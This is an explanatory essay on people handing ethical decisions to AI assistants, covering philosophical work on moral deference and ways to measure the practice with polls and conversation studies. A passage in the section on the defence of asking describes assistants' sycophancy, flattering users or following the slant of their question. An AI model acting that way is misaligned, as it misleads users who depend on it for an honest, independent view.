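# Whether people hand ethical decisions to AI assistants, and how to measure it

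## What counts as handing over an ethical decision

Moral outsourcing means letting an AI assistant do some or all of the work of an ethical decision that a person would ordinarily do. The assistants meant here are general-purpose conversational programs built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer typed or spoken requests and can often draft or send messages. An ethical decision is a choice about what is right, fair or owed to someone, even if the person making it would not call it ethical. People now ask assistants whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, whether to leave a partner, and how much of their weekend they owe an ageing parent.

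Philosophers were debating whether to take moral judgements from other people long before AI assistants existed, and measuring the practice requires the distinctions they drew. An assistant that concludes that a colleague deserves reporting, and writes the report, has taken over much of an ethical decision, while one that only looks up the number of a whistleblowing hotline has taken over none of it. Most requests fall between these two cases.

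### Six stages of one decision

In an invented but ordinary case, Dana and Marek sell office equipment for the same firm. While covering for the office manager, Dana sees that Marek has been claiming about £60 a month in mileage for client meetings he held by phone. Marek has recently separated from his wife and is short of money. He and Dana are also the two candidates for a team leader's post. Dana asks an AI assistant whether she should report him.

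By then Dana had already completed one stage herself, which was noticing that the claims raised more than a bookkeeping question. An assistant can take over that stage too. Suppose she had only asked it to reconcile the month's expenses, and it had added that the mileage looked false and that she might have a duty to tell someone. Or suppose it had corrected the totals without comment, and Dana never thought about the entries, though she would have stopped over them if she had checked them by hand. The second conversation would contain no ethical question, so anyone reading the record later would miss it.

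Framing means deciding what the question is, which facts matter and which options to consider. Dana asked about reporting. If the assistant accepts that framing and lists the ways to report (line manager, personnel department, anonymous hotline), talking privately to Marek is no longer under consideration, although no one has argued against it. The assistant can also treat the matter as one of company policy, friendship or fraud. The promotion may never come up, since Dana did not mention it.

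The assistant may next weigh the considerations. It might write that £60 a month is minor compared with the risk that Marek loses his job, or that colleagues who claim honestly are paying for him. Either statement contains a judgement about how much something matters, and Dana may absorb that judgement even if the reply ends by telling her that the choice is hers. The next step is the verdict that she should report him or need not, which is the easiest part to spot. The assistant may then act on the verdict by drafting the email to the manager and, if Dana has connected it to her mail account, sending it.

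Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Marek loses the post, finds out that Dana wrote the email, and asks her why. If she replies that she checked with the assistant and it told her to, she is trying to hand over that responsibility as well.

The phrase "moral outsourcing" was also first used about answering for results, but different people were doing the handing over. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who works on the evaluation of AI systems, explains in P&G Signal's *Human intelligence at the core* (2023) that she coined it in a TEDx talk to describe a habit she kept seeing in the technology industry, of attributing humanity to a technology. The podcast Future Around & Find Out describes her target as an excuse: "we blame tech for decisions that people make." Her examples are layoffs and refused medical cover, where people made the choice and AI gets the blame. Here, the phrase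 refers to users who hand over their own moral work, whoever ends up with the blame. Both senses apply when Dana tells Marek that the assistant made her do it.

A person can hand over one stage of a decision and keep the others, which makes handovers hard to count. Dana might leave the framing to the assistant but reach the verdict herself, and truthfully tell a survey researcher that she made up her own mind. Or she might reach the verdict alone and use the assistant only to word the email. A count of requests for a verdict would include neither conversation.

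In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, use a coarser division that is easier to apply to a transcript. They separate distorted beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not authentically the person's own, and actions out of line with the person's values, and they rate how severe the potential for each looks in a conversation. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, press the view that economic need overrides environmental protection without distorting the facts, or draft a public comment that misstates a position the person still holds. In Dana's case the equivalents would be a misread mileage log, a nudge towards ranking procedure above loyalty, and an email that uses "fraud" where she would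 have written "mistakes". In this scheme, framing falls partly under beliefs and partly under value judgements, and noticing has no obvious place.

### Information, persuasion, deference and delegation

Replies to a question like Dana's tend to mix several kinds of help. In a single message, an assistant may quote the expenses policy, argue that honest colleagues bear the cost, conclude that she should report Marek, and offer a draft. Whether she has handed over the decision depends on which parts she uses and how she uses them.

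She may take only information. She learns that the policy treats false mileage as misconduct, then does the moral thinking herself. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) gives a similar example, in which an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to contribute more to the wedding. If the friend says the parents would be upset, and the couple drop the idea for that reason, they may have relied on her only to predict the parents' reaction and made the moral judgment themselves.

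If the argument about honest colleagues instead convinces Dana, so that she would now make it herself, that is persuasion. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) calls this kind of learning "inspiration" and contrasts it with deference. In its example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining or point at the window. She learns the same thing either way, but her knowledge depends on him in the first case and on her own eyes in the second.

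Dana defers when she adopts the verdict because the assistant gave it. She delegates when she lets the assistant make or carry out the choice, and she may then never form a view of her own. Sliwa emphasizes the difference between relying on others for a belief to make one's own decision and having someone else decide.

With a chance to intervene, or at least to ask, an observer could tell the cases apart as follows.

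| To separate | What to do, and what to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Information from persuasion | Give Dana the facts in the reply without the argument. If she reaches the same verdict, the facts did the work. |
| Information from deference | Give her every relevant fact first, then a bare verdict. If the bare verdict changes her mind, she is deferring. |
| Persuasion from deference | Tell her later that the reply came from a faulty version of the program. A conclusion she holds for its reasons survives; one she holds on trust weakens. |
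| Information from delegation | Stop the assistant after the facts. An informed user goes on to decide. A delegating user waits for the next step. |
| Persuasion from delegation | Have the assistant reverse course without giving a reason. A persuaded user objects. A delegating user lets it through. |
| Deference from delegation | Before anything goes to the manager, ask whether reporting Marek is right. A deferring user has an answer, if a borrowed one. A delegating user may have none. |

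Discrediting the source is probably the most useful of these tests. It follows from Landes and colleagues' point about authority that anyone who finds out an expert's degree was fake gains a reason to doubt everything they learned from that expert. But if the assistant also supplied the facts, the warning would make Dana doubt those too, and she would waver even if she had been fully persuaded. She would have to see the policy and the mileage log herself beforehand, so that only the moral part of the reply still depends on trust.

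People can also accept reasons on trust. Dana might repeat "honest colleagues bear the cost" just as she would repeat the verdict. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, treat testimony about moral reasons as central to the debate on deference. They discuss Tobias Steinig's objection that anyone who passes on reasons is arguing or instructing rather than testifying. A measurer does not have to settle where testimony ends, but should be slow to accept a recited reason as proof of persuasion. A better test is to ask Dana about a case in which the firm pays every representative a flat travel allowance, so that Marek's claims cost his colleagues nothing, and check whether she sees that her argument no longer applies.

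People can also shift towards the assistant's view without deferring to it. When they learn that someone disagrees with them, they may become less confident, suspend judgement, or switch sides. If Dana goes from fairly sure that she should keep quiet to only half sure, she has treated the reply as evidence but has not yet adopted the assistant's verdict. A study that records only average movement on a rating scale cannot distinguish these reactions.

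A verdict can also be phrased as a question. Landes and colleagues note that a pointed question can assert a moral claim as firmly as a statement can. An assistant that asks "Are you sure you want to cost a newly separated man his job?" is advising against reporting.

### Compared with what?

The definition of moral outsourcing includes the words "would ordinarily have done", so every measure of it depends on a counterfactual claim about what the person would have decided, or whom they would have asked, without the assistant.

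How much moral outsourcing the assistant's reply represents depends on what Dana would have done without it. Left alone, she might have brooded for a week and done nothing. A friend who knew the office would have asked about the promotion within a minute. A priest would have drawn on a tradition with its own views on loyalty and false witness. A search engine would have returned the firm's policy and a few hundred strangers disagreeing on a forum, and left her to choose among them. If Dana would otherwise have called her sister and done as her sister said, the assistant has replaced the sister, and Dana does as much of the thinking as she would have anyway. If she would have thought it through alone, she has handed over a lot of that thinking. If she would have forgotten the whole thing, the assistant may have caused more moral thinking than it replaced.

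Solitary reflection is a simple baseline, but it overstates how independently people make ethical decisions. Sliwa writes that we all ask for moral advice, and for good reasons. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, similarly remark that when we face a choice, we imagine what people we think highly of would say. We can therefore conclude little from a finding that users adopt an assistant's verdicts until we check how readily the same users adopt a friend's.

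A conversation record shows only what happened. An experimenter can ask for Dana's verdict before she sees the reply, or assign some people to an assistant and others to a friend or to nobody. Someone working from transcripts can do neither, so they have to infer what would have happened otherwise or ask Dana to guess afterwards.

### Is moral deference a loss?

Nothing so far implies that handing over a decision is bad. Whether it is bad depends on a dispute in moral philosophy that was originally about human advisers.

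The philosopher Alison Hills makes the fullest case against moral deference in *Moral Testimony* (2013). She observes that it seems fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but something seems off if you ask whether it is permissible to eat them and simply accept what the friend says. She calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". A person who trusts it bases their judgement entirely on someone else's. Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) takes its title from the same oddity. Andow tested the intuition empirically in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?* and confirmed that people think differently about testimony on moral and on descriptive matters, so the intuition does not seem to be limited to philosophers.

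Hills thinks relying on the friend is odd because, even if the friend is reliable and you come away knowing something true, you lack moral understanding. By this she means a grasp of why the claim is true, which she spells out as a set of abilities. Suppose Dana really ought to report Marek, and the reason is the cost to honest colleagues. To understand this, Dana must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reason and identify the right reason when given the conclusion, and to do both in similar cases where the details differ, such as when a manager rounds up his overtime. These abilities take practice, and hearing about them is usually not enough.

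Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps a person judge new cases correctly, and it lets her do the right thing for the right reasons, which philosophers call morally worthy action. In Kant's example, two shopkeepers give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first acts worthily. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be decent, but he isn't acting for the reasons that make the action right.

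Hills has stated this view with varying strength. In a passage that Sliwa quotes from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she calls it "unacceptable" for a mature adult to refuse to think moral questions through. In the later paper, she says that deference is typically less than ideal but not always wrong, and that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

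Hills's argument applies to Dana most strongly if the assistant replies "report him" and stops. She would have nothing to say to Marek, and when the manager's overtime comes up she would have nothing to go on except another query. But assistants seldom stop there and tend to give many reasons, so Hills's pure case is less common in chats than in philosophy papers. Her objection then depends on whether Dana takes up the reasons or scrolls past them. Follow-up questions may help. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony, unlike the mainly deferential kind, can be a source of moral understanding. If Dana asks whether it would matter that Marek was cheating a client instead of the firm, she is practising the abilities on Hills's list.

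McGrath (2026) still defends a closely related explanation. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk at the Australian National University in August, she argues that people who purely defer may well do what is right, but cannot do it for the reasons that make it right. She argues against Sliwa, who blames the puzzle on badly chosen examples, and Williamson, who argued in 2025 that the discomfort is a parochial preference for autonomy, better suited to therapy than to theory. She also claims that her account handles artificial moral advisers better than recent accounts based on authenticity do.

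In earlier work, which Sliwa quotes at length, McGrath raised the further worry that we can check somebody's moral record only against our own moral judgement, whereas we can check a weather forecaster against the weather. Dana can compare the assistant's arithmetic with the receipts, but she has no independent record of whether it was right about the last hundred disloyal colleagues. Sliwa replies that Dana has no such record for her own judgement either, so the missing check gives her no reason to prefer her own judgement to the assistant's. This answers the worry about checking, but not McGrath's point about acting for the right reasons, which Sliwa takes up separately.

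### The defence of asking

Sliwa generally replaces the strange examples with familiar ones. In one of hers, a girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. She knows that people make excuses for their friends, but also that if she tries to correct for this, she may mistake harmless jokes for cruelty. So she asks someone else, and few readers would object to that. Sliwa finds two good reasons for asking in such cases: your own interests may bias you, or the other person may be better at telling fair from unfair, much as an experienced radiologist sees things in an X-ray that a student misses.

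She then argues that the examples which make deference look bad involve other faults. A man who phones a friend to ask whether a drowning child matters more than his suit is alarming because he doesn't already know. A woman who gives up meat on one friend's word has relied on a single person to settle a question on which thoughtful people disagree, and would have reached the opposite belief if she had asked someone else. A daughter who takes every hard choice to her mother, and then blames her mother when it goes wrong, wants to avoid responsibility rather than get advice. Each fault also occurs outside ethics. For example, a buyer can't settle whether a disputed Monet is genuine by picking one expert.

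Sliwa also gives a reason to doubt that continued reflection is a sign of health. Hills distinguishes taking advice, where you scrutinize what you hear, from trusting testimony, where you simply believe it. Sliwa disagrees with how Hills draws this distinction. She thinks all testimony deserves some scrutiny, since even a generally reliable doctor shouldn't be believed if he recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. She also thinks some advice is useful because it ends deliberation, since a biased person who keeps thinking may just reason her way back to what suits her.

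Dana fits this description fairly well, since she gains if Marek loses out. Her own reflection is suspect, so on Sliwa's view she has an excellent reason to consult somebody with no stake in the promotion. But the assistant may not be impartial either, because it has heard only Dana's side and she did not mention that she stands to gain. Assistants are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the case supports, and Sharma and colleagues note that training on human feedback can encourage it. If the assistant follows the slant of Dana's question, it cannot correct that slant. Sliwa's warning about controversy also applies, because decent people disagree about whether to report a struggling colleague over £60. If a differently worded question would have produced the opposite verdict, Dana has learned little from the one she got.

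So the defence holds only if the adviser is reliable on this particular question and does not share the asker's bias. A friend from another department might meet these conditions, but whether an assistant does is an empirical question. On moral worth, Sliwa argues that a person who seeks reliable advice because she wants to get things right is already acting for a good reason, and that if her later action earns less than full credit, the fault lies in her ignorance, not in her asking. Hills grants that Sliwa's three faults explain some of the puzzle but leaves open whether they explain all of it.

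Some philosophers have tried to narrow the disagreement. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony poses a distinctive puzzle and holds that its legitimacy depends partly on contingent facts. A reply, *Moral testimony pessimism*, defends the idea that relying on others is in some way regrettable, but treats this as a loss that other considerations can outweigh. That seems the most sensible form of the objection. It also means that the size of the loss matters, and philosophers can't determine its size by argument.

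### An adviser that applies your own values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor", a program that tells users what they ought to do by the users' own standards. Its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". This design would remove much of the worry about handing over ethical decisions. They model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, is impartial and consistent, and feels no distorting passion. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor takes its values from the user.

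The case for handing over an ethical decision is that people miss relevant information, depart from principles they consciously hold, and fail to act on judgements they have already made. For example, someone who cares about recycling throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, and someone who cares about animals picks a restaurant by its sign. A program with information about both the user's values and the relevant facts would choose better, bringing her actions closer to her own ideals.

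Dana is harder to help than the diner, who has a fixed value and lacks only the facts. She has most of the facts, but she has not ranked her two values, honesty towards the firm and loyalty to a man in trouble, so "if these are your principles" gives her nothing to follow. Giubilini and Savulescu foresee users who cannot state their principles, and suggest that the program ask them a series of questions and work out the rules from the answers. But whoever picks the questions does some of the framing. A program that asks Dana how she feels about fraud will infer different rules than one that asks how she feels about informers. The proposal also includes "moral filters", limits that a panel of experts would set in advance, so even if the program worked as proposed, the values would not be wholly the user's.

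Giubilini and Savulescu answer the charge that users would simply obey. They argue that the advice will sometimes look wrong to the user, who must then adjust either her principles or her view of the case until the two are consistent, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Dana, for example, tells the program that honesty comes first, recoils when it advises her to report Marek, and realizes that honesty is not her highest principle.

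Landes and colleagues doubt that many people would recoil. Users who have entered their own values may feel that they did their moral thinking when they set the program up, and people already tend to think their own values are better than everyone else's. The program then becomes what they call an authority machine, which gives users no reason to question the values they entered. Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in which the program asks for reasons, points out contradictions, supplies facts and leaves the verdict to the user. But they concede that the user's stance matters as much as the form of the output, since people can treat a question as an order and an assertion as something to argue with.

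Developers have begun to try out such advisers with language models, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* combines several of them. Dana is most likely using a general assistant, which fits neither design. Nobody set it up with her values, and whether it gives reasons, questions or a verdict depends largely on how she asks.

### Three yardsticks

Sliwa's standard is ultimately whether people do the right thing. This is hard to measure, because scoring Dana would require an agreed answer about Marek. The other positions imply standards that don't require an agreed answer, and each would count a different set of people as having lost something.

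One yardstick is whether the verdict fits the person's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu build their adviser around it. Sharma and colleagues also rely on it when they say that deference is disempowering only if it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions at odds with a person's values. By values they mean guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. To apply the yardstick, someone has to record what Dana cares about before she opens the assistant, because it may have influenced the values she reports afterwards. Even then, a mismatch is ambiguous. If she put loyalty first on Monday and reported Marek on Wednesday, the assistant may have talked her out of her values, or she may have reconsidered and improved them.

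The yardstick Hills and McGrath point to is whether the person can give the reasons for a decision, and Hills's list of abilities is already close to a test. The items about similar cases are the demanding ones, since anyone can repeat a paragraph they have just read. This yardstick needs a control group because Giubilini and Savulescu cite work in moral psychology according to which people mostly judge by intuition and find their reasons later. If people who decide alone also explain their decisions badly, a poor explanation from Dana is no evidence that the assistant harmed her. The two yardsticks can also give different results. A contented user of the artificial moral advisor might get verdicts that fit her values perfectly for years without being able to explain any of them.

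The remaining question is whether the person could still decide alone. Landes and colleagues consider "decoupling", when the adviser is no longer available. They fear that someone who has only ever followed its advice will judge no better than before, or worse if they have lost moral skill through disuse ("moral deskilling"). Sharma and colleagues would count a lost skill as a harm only when it is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on it. People who have GPS, for example, can safely forget how to steer by the stars. Judging what one owes to a colleague is a strong candidate for an integral skill. Dana's conversation about Marek cannot show whether she still has it. To find out, someone would have to watch her handle a similar case without access to the assistant.

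## Counting how often people bring ethical decisions to an assistant

Researchers can ask people whether they consult an assistant, or they can sort a large sample of conversations by topic. In US polls from the first half of 2026, 10% to 25% of adults, depending on the poll, said they go to AI for personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of conversations with Claude as requests for personal guidance, and labeled only a small part of those "ethics". These figures can all be right because they are shares of different things, but none of them is a count of ethical decisions.

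### What people tell pollsters

The poll with the largest sample produced the lowest figure. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Of the half who use chatbots, 20% said they do so "for emotional support or advice", which comes to 10% of all adults. A month later, Quinnipiac University (2026) published a poll in which 15% of Americans said they had used AI tools for "personal advice", one of eight activities listed. In early April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,082 adult citizens what they had ever used AI to do for its *AI Usage* poll, and 25% of those who saw the item "get advice on a personal matter" said yes.

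Use cannot have more than doubled in seven weeks, and sampling error is too small to account for the gap (Pew's margin is 1.6 points, YouGov's 3.9 for the full sample). The wording probably explains most of it. "Do you ever use" suggests a habit, while "have you ever used" also covers someone who tried it once. Pew asked about chatbots, which 51% of its respondents don't use, while YouGov asked about AI tools, which only 31% of its respondents said they never use. Many people will also read "emotional support or advice" as emotional support or emotional advice. Dana, who wanted to know whether to report Marek's mileage claims, was not looking for comfort and would have had no reason to say yes.

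Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) shows how wording affects poll results from the same group of people. Three *Washington Post* journalists helped write the questionnaire, and YouGov did the interviews in May. Of 4,031 adult internet users, 1,000 qualified as what the university calls AI companion users, or 27% after weighting. To qualify, people only had to have used AI in the past six months for one of seven purposes. The first was amusing themselves, which two thirds of those who qualified had done, so the 27% is not the share who confide in a chatbot.

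Within this group, 38% had asked for advice in the past six months on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. But 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. In the full results, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 16% said they don't talk with AI about making personal decisions, which leaves 84% who do. As shares of all adult internet users, these come to about 10%, 14% and 23%. So the answers from one set of respondents in one week span nearly the whole range between Pew's and YouGov's figures.

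The 84% is the least trustworthy of the three figures. It comes from a question about how *helpful* people find AI for personal decisions, with "I don't talk with AI about this topic" as the last option. Some people will rate the help without thinking about whether they ever asked for any, because the wording implies that they did. The 38% can miss cases like Dana's. She could truthfully leave that box empty, since she would think of Marek as a problem at work.

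All these polls also count a good deal that has nothing to do with ethics. Someone who asks whether to move to a bigger flat, for example, counts as having sought personal advice. The polls' categories are too broad in some ways and too narrow in others to measure moral outsourcing, and reweighting the responses can't fix that.

### Asking about moral advice directly

In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked people directly, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" People answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers ran two preregistered studies, meaning they filed their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first had 348 participants in March 2025, and the second had 347 that September. All were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers balanced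 the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

The two studies examined whether religious people hold back from asking a chatbot for moral advice, and found that they ask more often. The correlation between how often people pray or attend services and how often they seek such advice was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, and it remained after controlling for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. Religious practice therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people seek moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation was weaker when people rated how religious they were (0.21 and 0.27).

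A general habit of seeking moral advice explained most of the link between being religious and consulting AI. Zheng and colleagues measured this habit by recording how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Considered alone, it accounted for 81% of the association in the first study and 66% in the second. The belief that chatbots are a trusted authority on moral matters accounted for a smaller part. The researchers conclude that religious people consult AI in addition to their other advisers.

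Another possible reading is that religious participants define moral advice more broadly. The design cannot rule this out, because the questionnaire let each person decide what counts. Someone who prays daily may see a quarrel with a sister as a moral matter, while a less religious neighbour would call it a family problem. The first person would then report more moral advice from every source, including chatbots, even if both had asked the same questions. The researchers mention a bias in the opposite direction, since religious participants might under-report a habit they think their faith disapproves of.

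These studies mainly report correlations, which show who asks more often but not how many people ask at all. The data are public, so anyone could count how many participants answered "never". That count would only describe Prolific users in 2025, who spend more time at a screen than most people.

### Approving of it and doing it

Polls about whether people accept AI advice on ethics give larger numbers, but they don't measure how often people ask for it. The clearest example is a pair of surveys of Latter-day Saints in the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?*, researchers including Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon surveyed 1,797 self-identified church members in 2025 and 2026. Acceptance of AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about 25% to 42%. The share willing to discuss their "personal worthiness" with a chatbot, a conversation members normally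 have with a bishop, rose from 17% to 29%.

That is a steep rise for one year. Approval of AI for studying the gospel fell from 72% to 67% over the same period, so the rise doesn't seem to reflect greater approval of AI in general. The starting point may be unreliable, though. Deseret News (2025), describing what appears to be the same team's first survey, gave 21% for ethical advice, 14% for worthiness discussions and 56%, rather than 72%, for gospel study. A polling company ran surveys in both years, but students at Brigham Young University-Idaho did additional research only in 2025. If the two accounts draw on different parts of the 2025 data, a change in who answered could explain some of the rise.

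These are attitudes, and a member may or may not have asked a chatbot about an ethical dilemma, whether or not they approve of doing so. YouGov's question offered separate answers for behavior and willingness. It found that 25% had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, 19% had not but would consider it, and 50% had not and would not. Combining the first two groups would overstate the share who had asked, raising it from 25% to 44%.

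Beliefs about what AI can do are even less direct evidence of how often people bring it ethical decisions. Rainie and Husser found that 42% of their AI companion users agreed that AI "makes moral judgments about right and wrong", while 28% disagreed. Agreement was stronger among daily users. This is hard to interpret, since a person could agree because a chatbot once refused to help with something, without ever having wanted its judgement.

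### Sorting conversations by topic

Conversation records don't depend on what people remember or admit. For its study, Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used a version of Claude to pick out those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, typically with questions like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". Requests for objective information or general opinions were excluded. This left 37,657 conversations, or 5.9% of the 639,000.

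The grader then sorted these into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, finance, law, health and wellness, parenting, ethics, and spirituality. Health and wellness made up 27%, career 26%, relationships 12%, and finance 11%. Each conversation received one label, based on its most prominent topic if it touched on several domains.

That last rule affects the count of ethical decisions more than anything else here. Dana's conversation would most likely go under career. A man's question about whether he may leave his ill wife would go under relationships, and a woman's question about whether to lend her brother money again would go under finance. The ethics label is left for conversations in which the moral question stands out more than its subject, and those are rare in ordinary life. One of the written answers that Elon University collected from users shows the same pattern.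 The respondent had told the chatbot about a relationship and asked "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?" The second half asks for a moral verdict, but the university filed the answer under relationships and interpersonal problems, as most people would.

### A floor and a ceiling

Neither the label "ethics" nor the category "personal guidance" matches the set of conversations in which people bring an ethical decision to an assistant, so these figures can at best serve as bounds. The conversations labelled "ethics" give a lower bound, because nearly all of them should qualify. All personal guidance conversations give an upper bound, on the generous assumption that every request for guidance contains an ethical decision.

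The upper estimate is 5.9% of conversations, which counts all guidance conversations. The lower estimate counts only those in the ethics domain. Ethics was not among the four largest domains, so its share of guidance conversations was at most finance's 11%, or about 4,100 conversations (0.65% of the whole sample). It was probably much lower, because the five smaller domains together made up less than a quarter of guidance conversations. If ethics had an average share for those five, it would account for roughly 0.3% of all conversations.

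Where the estimate falls between the floor and the ceiling depends on which domains one counts as ethical. The lower figure in each range below assumes that hardly any conversations got the ethics label, and the higher figure assumes that 11% did.

| What counts as an ethical decision | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only conversations labelled "ethics" | at most 11% | at most 0.65% |
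| Ethics and relationships | 12% to 23% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Ethics, relationships and career | 38% to 49% | 2.2% to 2.9% |
| All personal guidance | 100% | 5.9% |

The upper bound is at least nine times the lower bound, even though users' behaviour is the same in every row. A newspaper could cite the same study to report either that fewer than one conversation in 150 is about ethics or that one in 17 is.

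Reading some of the conversations would narrow the range. Coders could take a few hundred at random from each domain, apply a written definition of an ethical decision, and weight the results by domain size. I expect the share involving ethical decisions to be high for relationships and parenting and low for health. It could be high or low for career, and that domain is large enough to greatly affect the overall estimate.

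The 5.9% figure is a fair upper limit for requests for guidance, but not for moral outsourcing in the full sense. It covers requests about what to *do*, so it may miss people who ask whether they were wrong to do something last week. It leaves out general questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, even if the person asking is about to decide what to cook. It also misses conversations with no request for guidance, as when Dana only has the assistant word her email or never notices the false mileage.

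### Why the two counts disagree

Up to a quarter of Americans have asked AI for personal advice, but only 6% of conversations with Claude involve any. The figures differ mainly because polls count people, and a single request is enough to count someone as a yes. If requests for guidance made up 5.9% of conversations and were spread evenly over users, 26% of users would have made at least one after five conversations, and about 70% after twenty. If instead a small group used the assistant only for guidance and nobody else asked for any, the share of people who ever ask would stay near 6% however long one watched. Both patterns produce the same share of conversations, so one can infer very little from it about how many people ask.

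Even if only 0.65% of conversations are about ethics, as under the narrowest definition, a person who has 100 conversations in a year has roughly an even chance of starting at least one about ethics, again assuming these conversations are spread evenly. Many people can therefore have such conversations even though they make up a small share of the records.

The two methods also reach different populations. In the Pew survey, 6% of US adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, and Anthropic cautions that Claude users are not representative. A single company also sees only part of each person's chatbot use. Nearly half of the users in the Elon poll regularly used two or more chatbots, and they may well use one for work and another for questions about their marriage.

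Forgetting lowers the poll figures. Someone who spent two minutes in January asking how to answer a hurtful message may have forgotten it by May, particularly if it was one of thirty things she asked that week. Embarrassment probably lowers them too. In the Elon poll, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, and that includes pollsters, even those who ask their questions online. Conversation records include both the forgotten and the embarrassing requests, although people leave things out of those conversations too, as Dana did when she never mentioned the promotion.

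Automated sorting can also make mistakes, either by missing conversations that belong in a category or by adding ones that don't. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grader's results by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Even a low error rate matters for a category as small as ethics. If 0.3% of all conversations belonged there and the grader wrongly added one in every 500 of the others, two in five of the conversations labelled "ethics" would be mistakes.

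### Whom they would have asked instead

Counting requests can't show what the assistant replaced. Anthropic found that 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This is a minimum, because people don't usually list their other advisers when they ask an assistant a question. The researchers point out that the figure also doesn't show whom people would have asked if Claude had not been there.

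A few users told Claude, unprompted, that they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional. For them, the alternative may have been no advice at all. Zheng and colleagues found that people who ask chatbots also tend to ask other people, which suggests that chatbots are not simply replacing other advisers. But this finding concerns people's habits over time. A man who consults his priest, his brother and ChatGPT more often than most people do may still have taken this week's question only to ChatGPT.

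Surveys could do better on this than records can, if they asked about a decision instead of a habit. The opening might run: "Think of the last time you had to work out what was fair, or what you owed to someone. It might have been about a promise, a quarrel, money or a colleague." The word "ethical" does not appear, so nobody has to decide whether the case deserves it. The follow-up questions could be these:

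1. What was the decision about?
2. Whom or what did you consult, and in what order? (Partner, friend, relative, clergy, search engine, AI assistant, nobody.)
3. If you used an assistant, did you want facts, arguments, its opinion, or help with writing something?
4. What did you think you should do before you asked, and what did you think afterwards?
5. What would you have done if the assistant had not been available?

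The result would be a share of decisions, which the definition of moral outsourcing requires and which neither polls nor conversation records currently provide. It would include decisions people made alone or with a friend, so the assistant's share could be compared with the shares for those. The third question would show whether Dana looked up the expenses policy or asked for a verdict.

People answering this survey will recall dramatic decisions and forget small ones, and the fifth question invites them to guess. A diary study, in which people answer the same questions every evening for two weeks, would help with recall. A pollster could test how much the vocabulary matters by giving half the sample the wording above and asking the other half about their last "moral decision". Some respondents might also agree to share their chat history, so researchers could compare what people recall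 with what they typed.

Such a survey would have to be large. If 5% of the most recent decisions involved an assistant, a simple random sample of 2,000 people would estimate that share to within about one percentage point, but it would include only 100 such cases. The share of those who would otherwise have asked a friend would have a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing that to four or five points would take around 10,000 respondents, roughly twice as many as Pew interviewed.

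## Finding handed-over judgement in conversation records

A topic label can show that a conversation was about a marriage or a colleague, but finding out whether the user thought the matter through or just accepted the assistant's answer requires reading the conversation. In a study reported in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues used language models to read about 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website and rate how far users were handing over their beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

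### From transcripts to ratings

The random sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first used a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen all the conversations and remove those irrelevant to the subject, such as debugging code or looking up a definition. They told it to keep any doubtful cases. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think an assistant should empower such users. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total.

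A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measured the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four measured conditions that the researchers expected to make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and being in a vulnerable state. If a conversation reached moderate or severe on any of the three distortion scales, the model also checked it for signs that the harm had actually happened.

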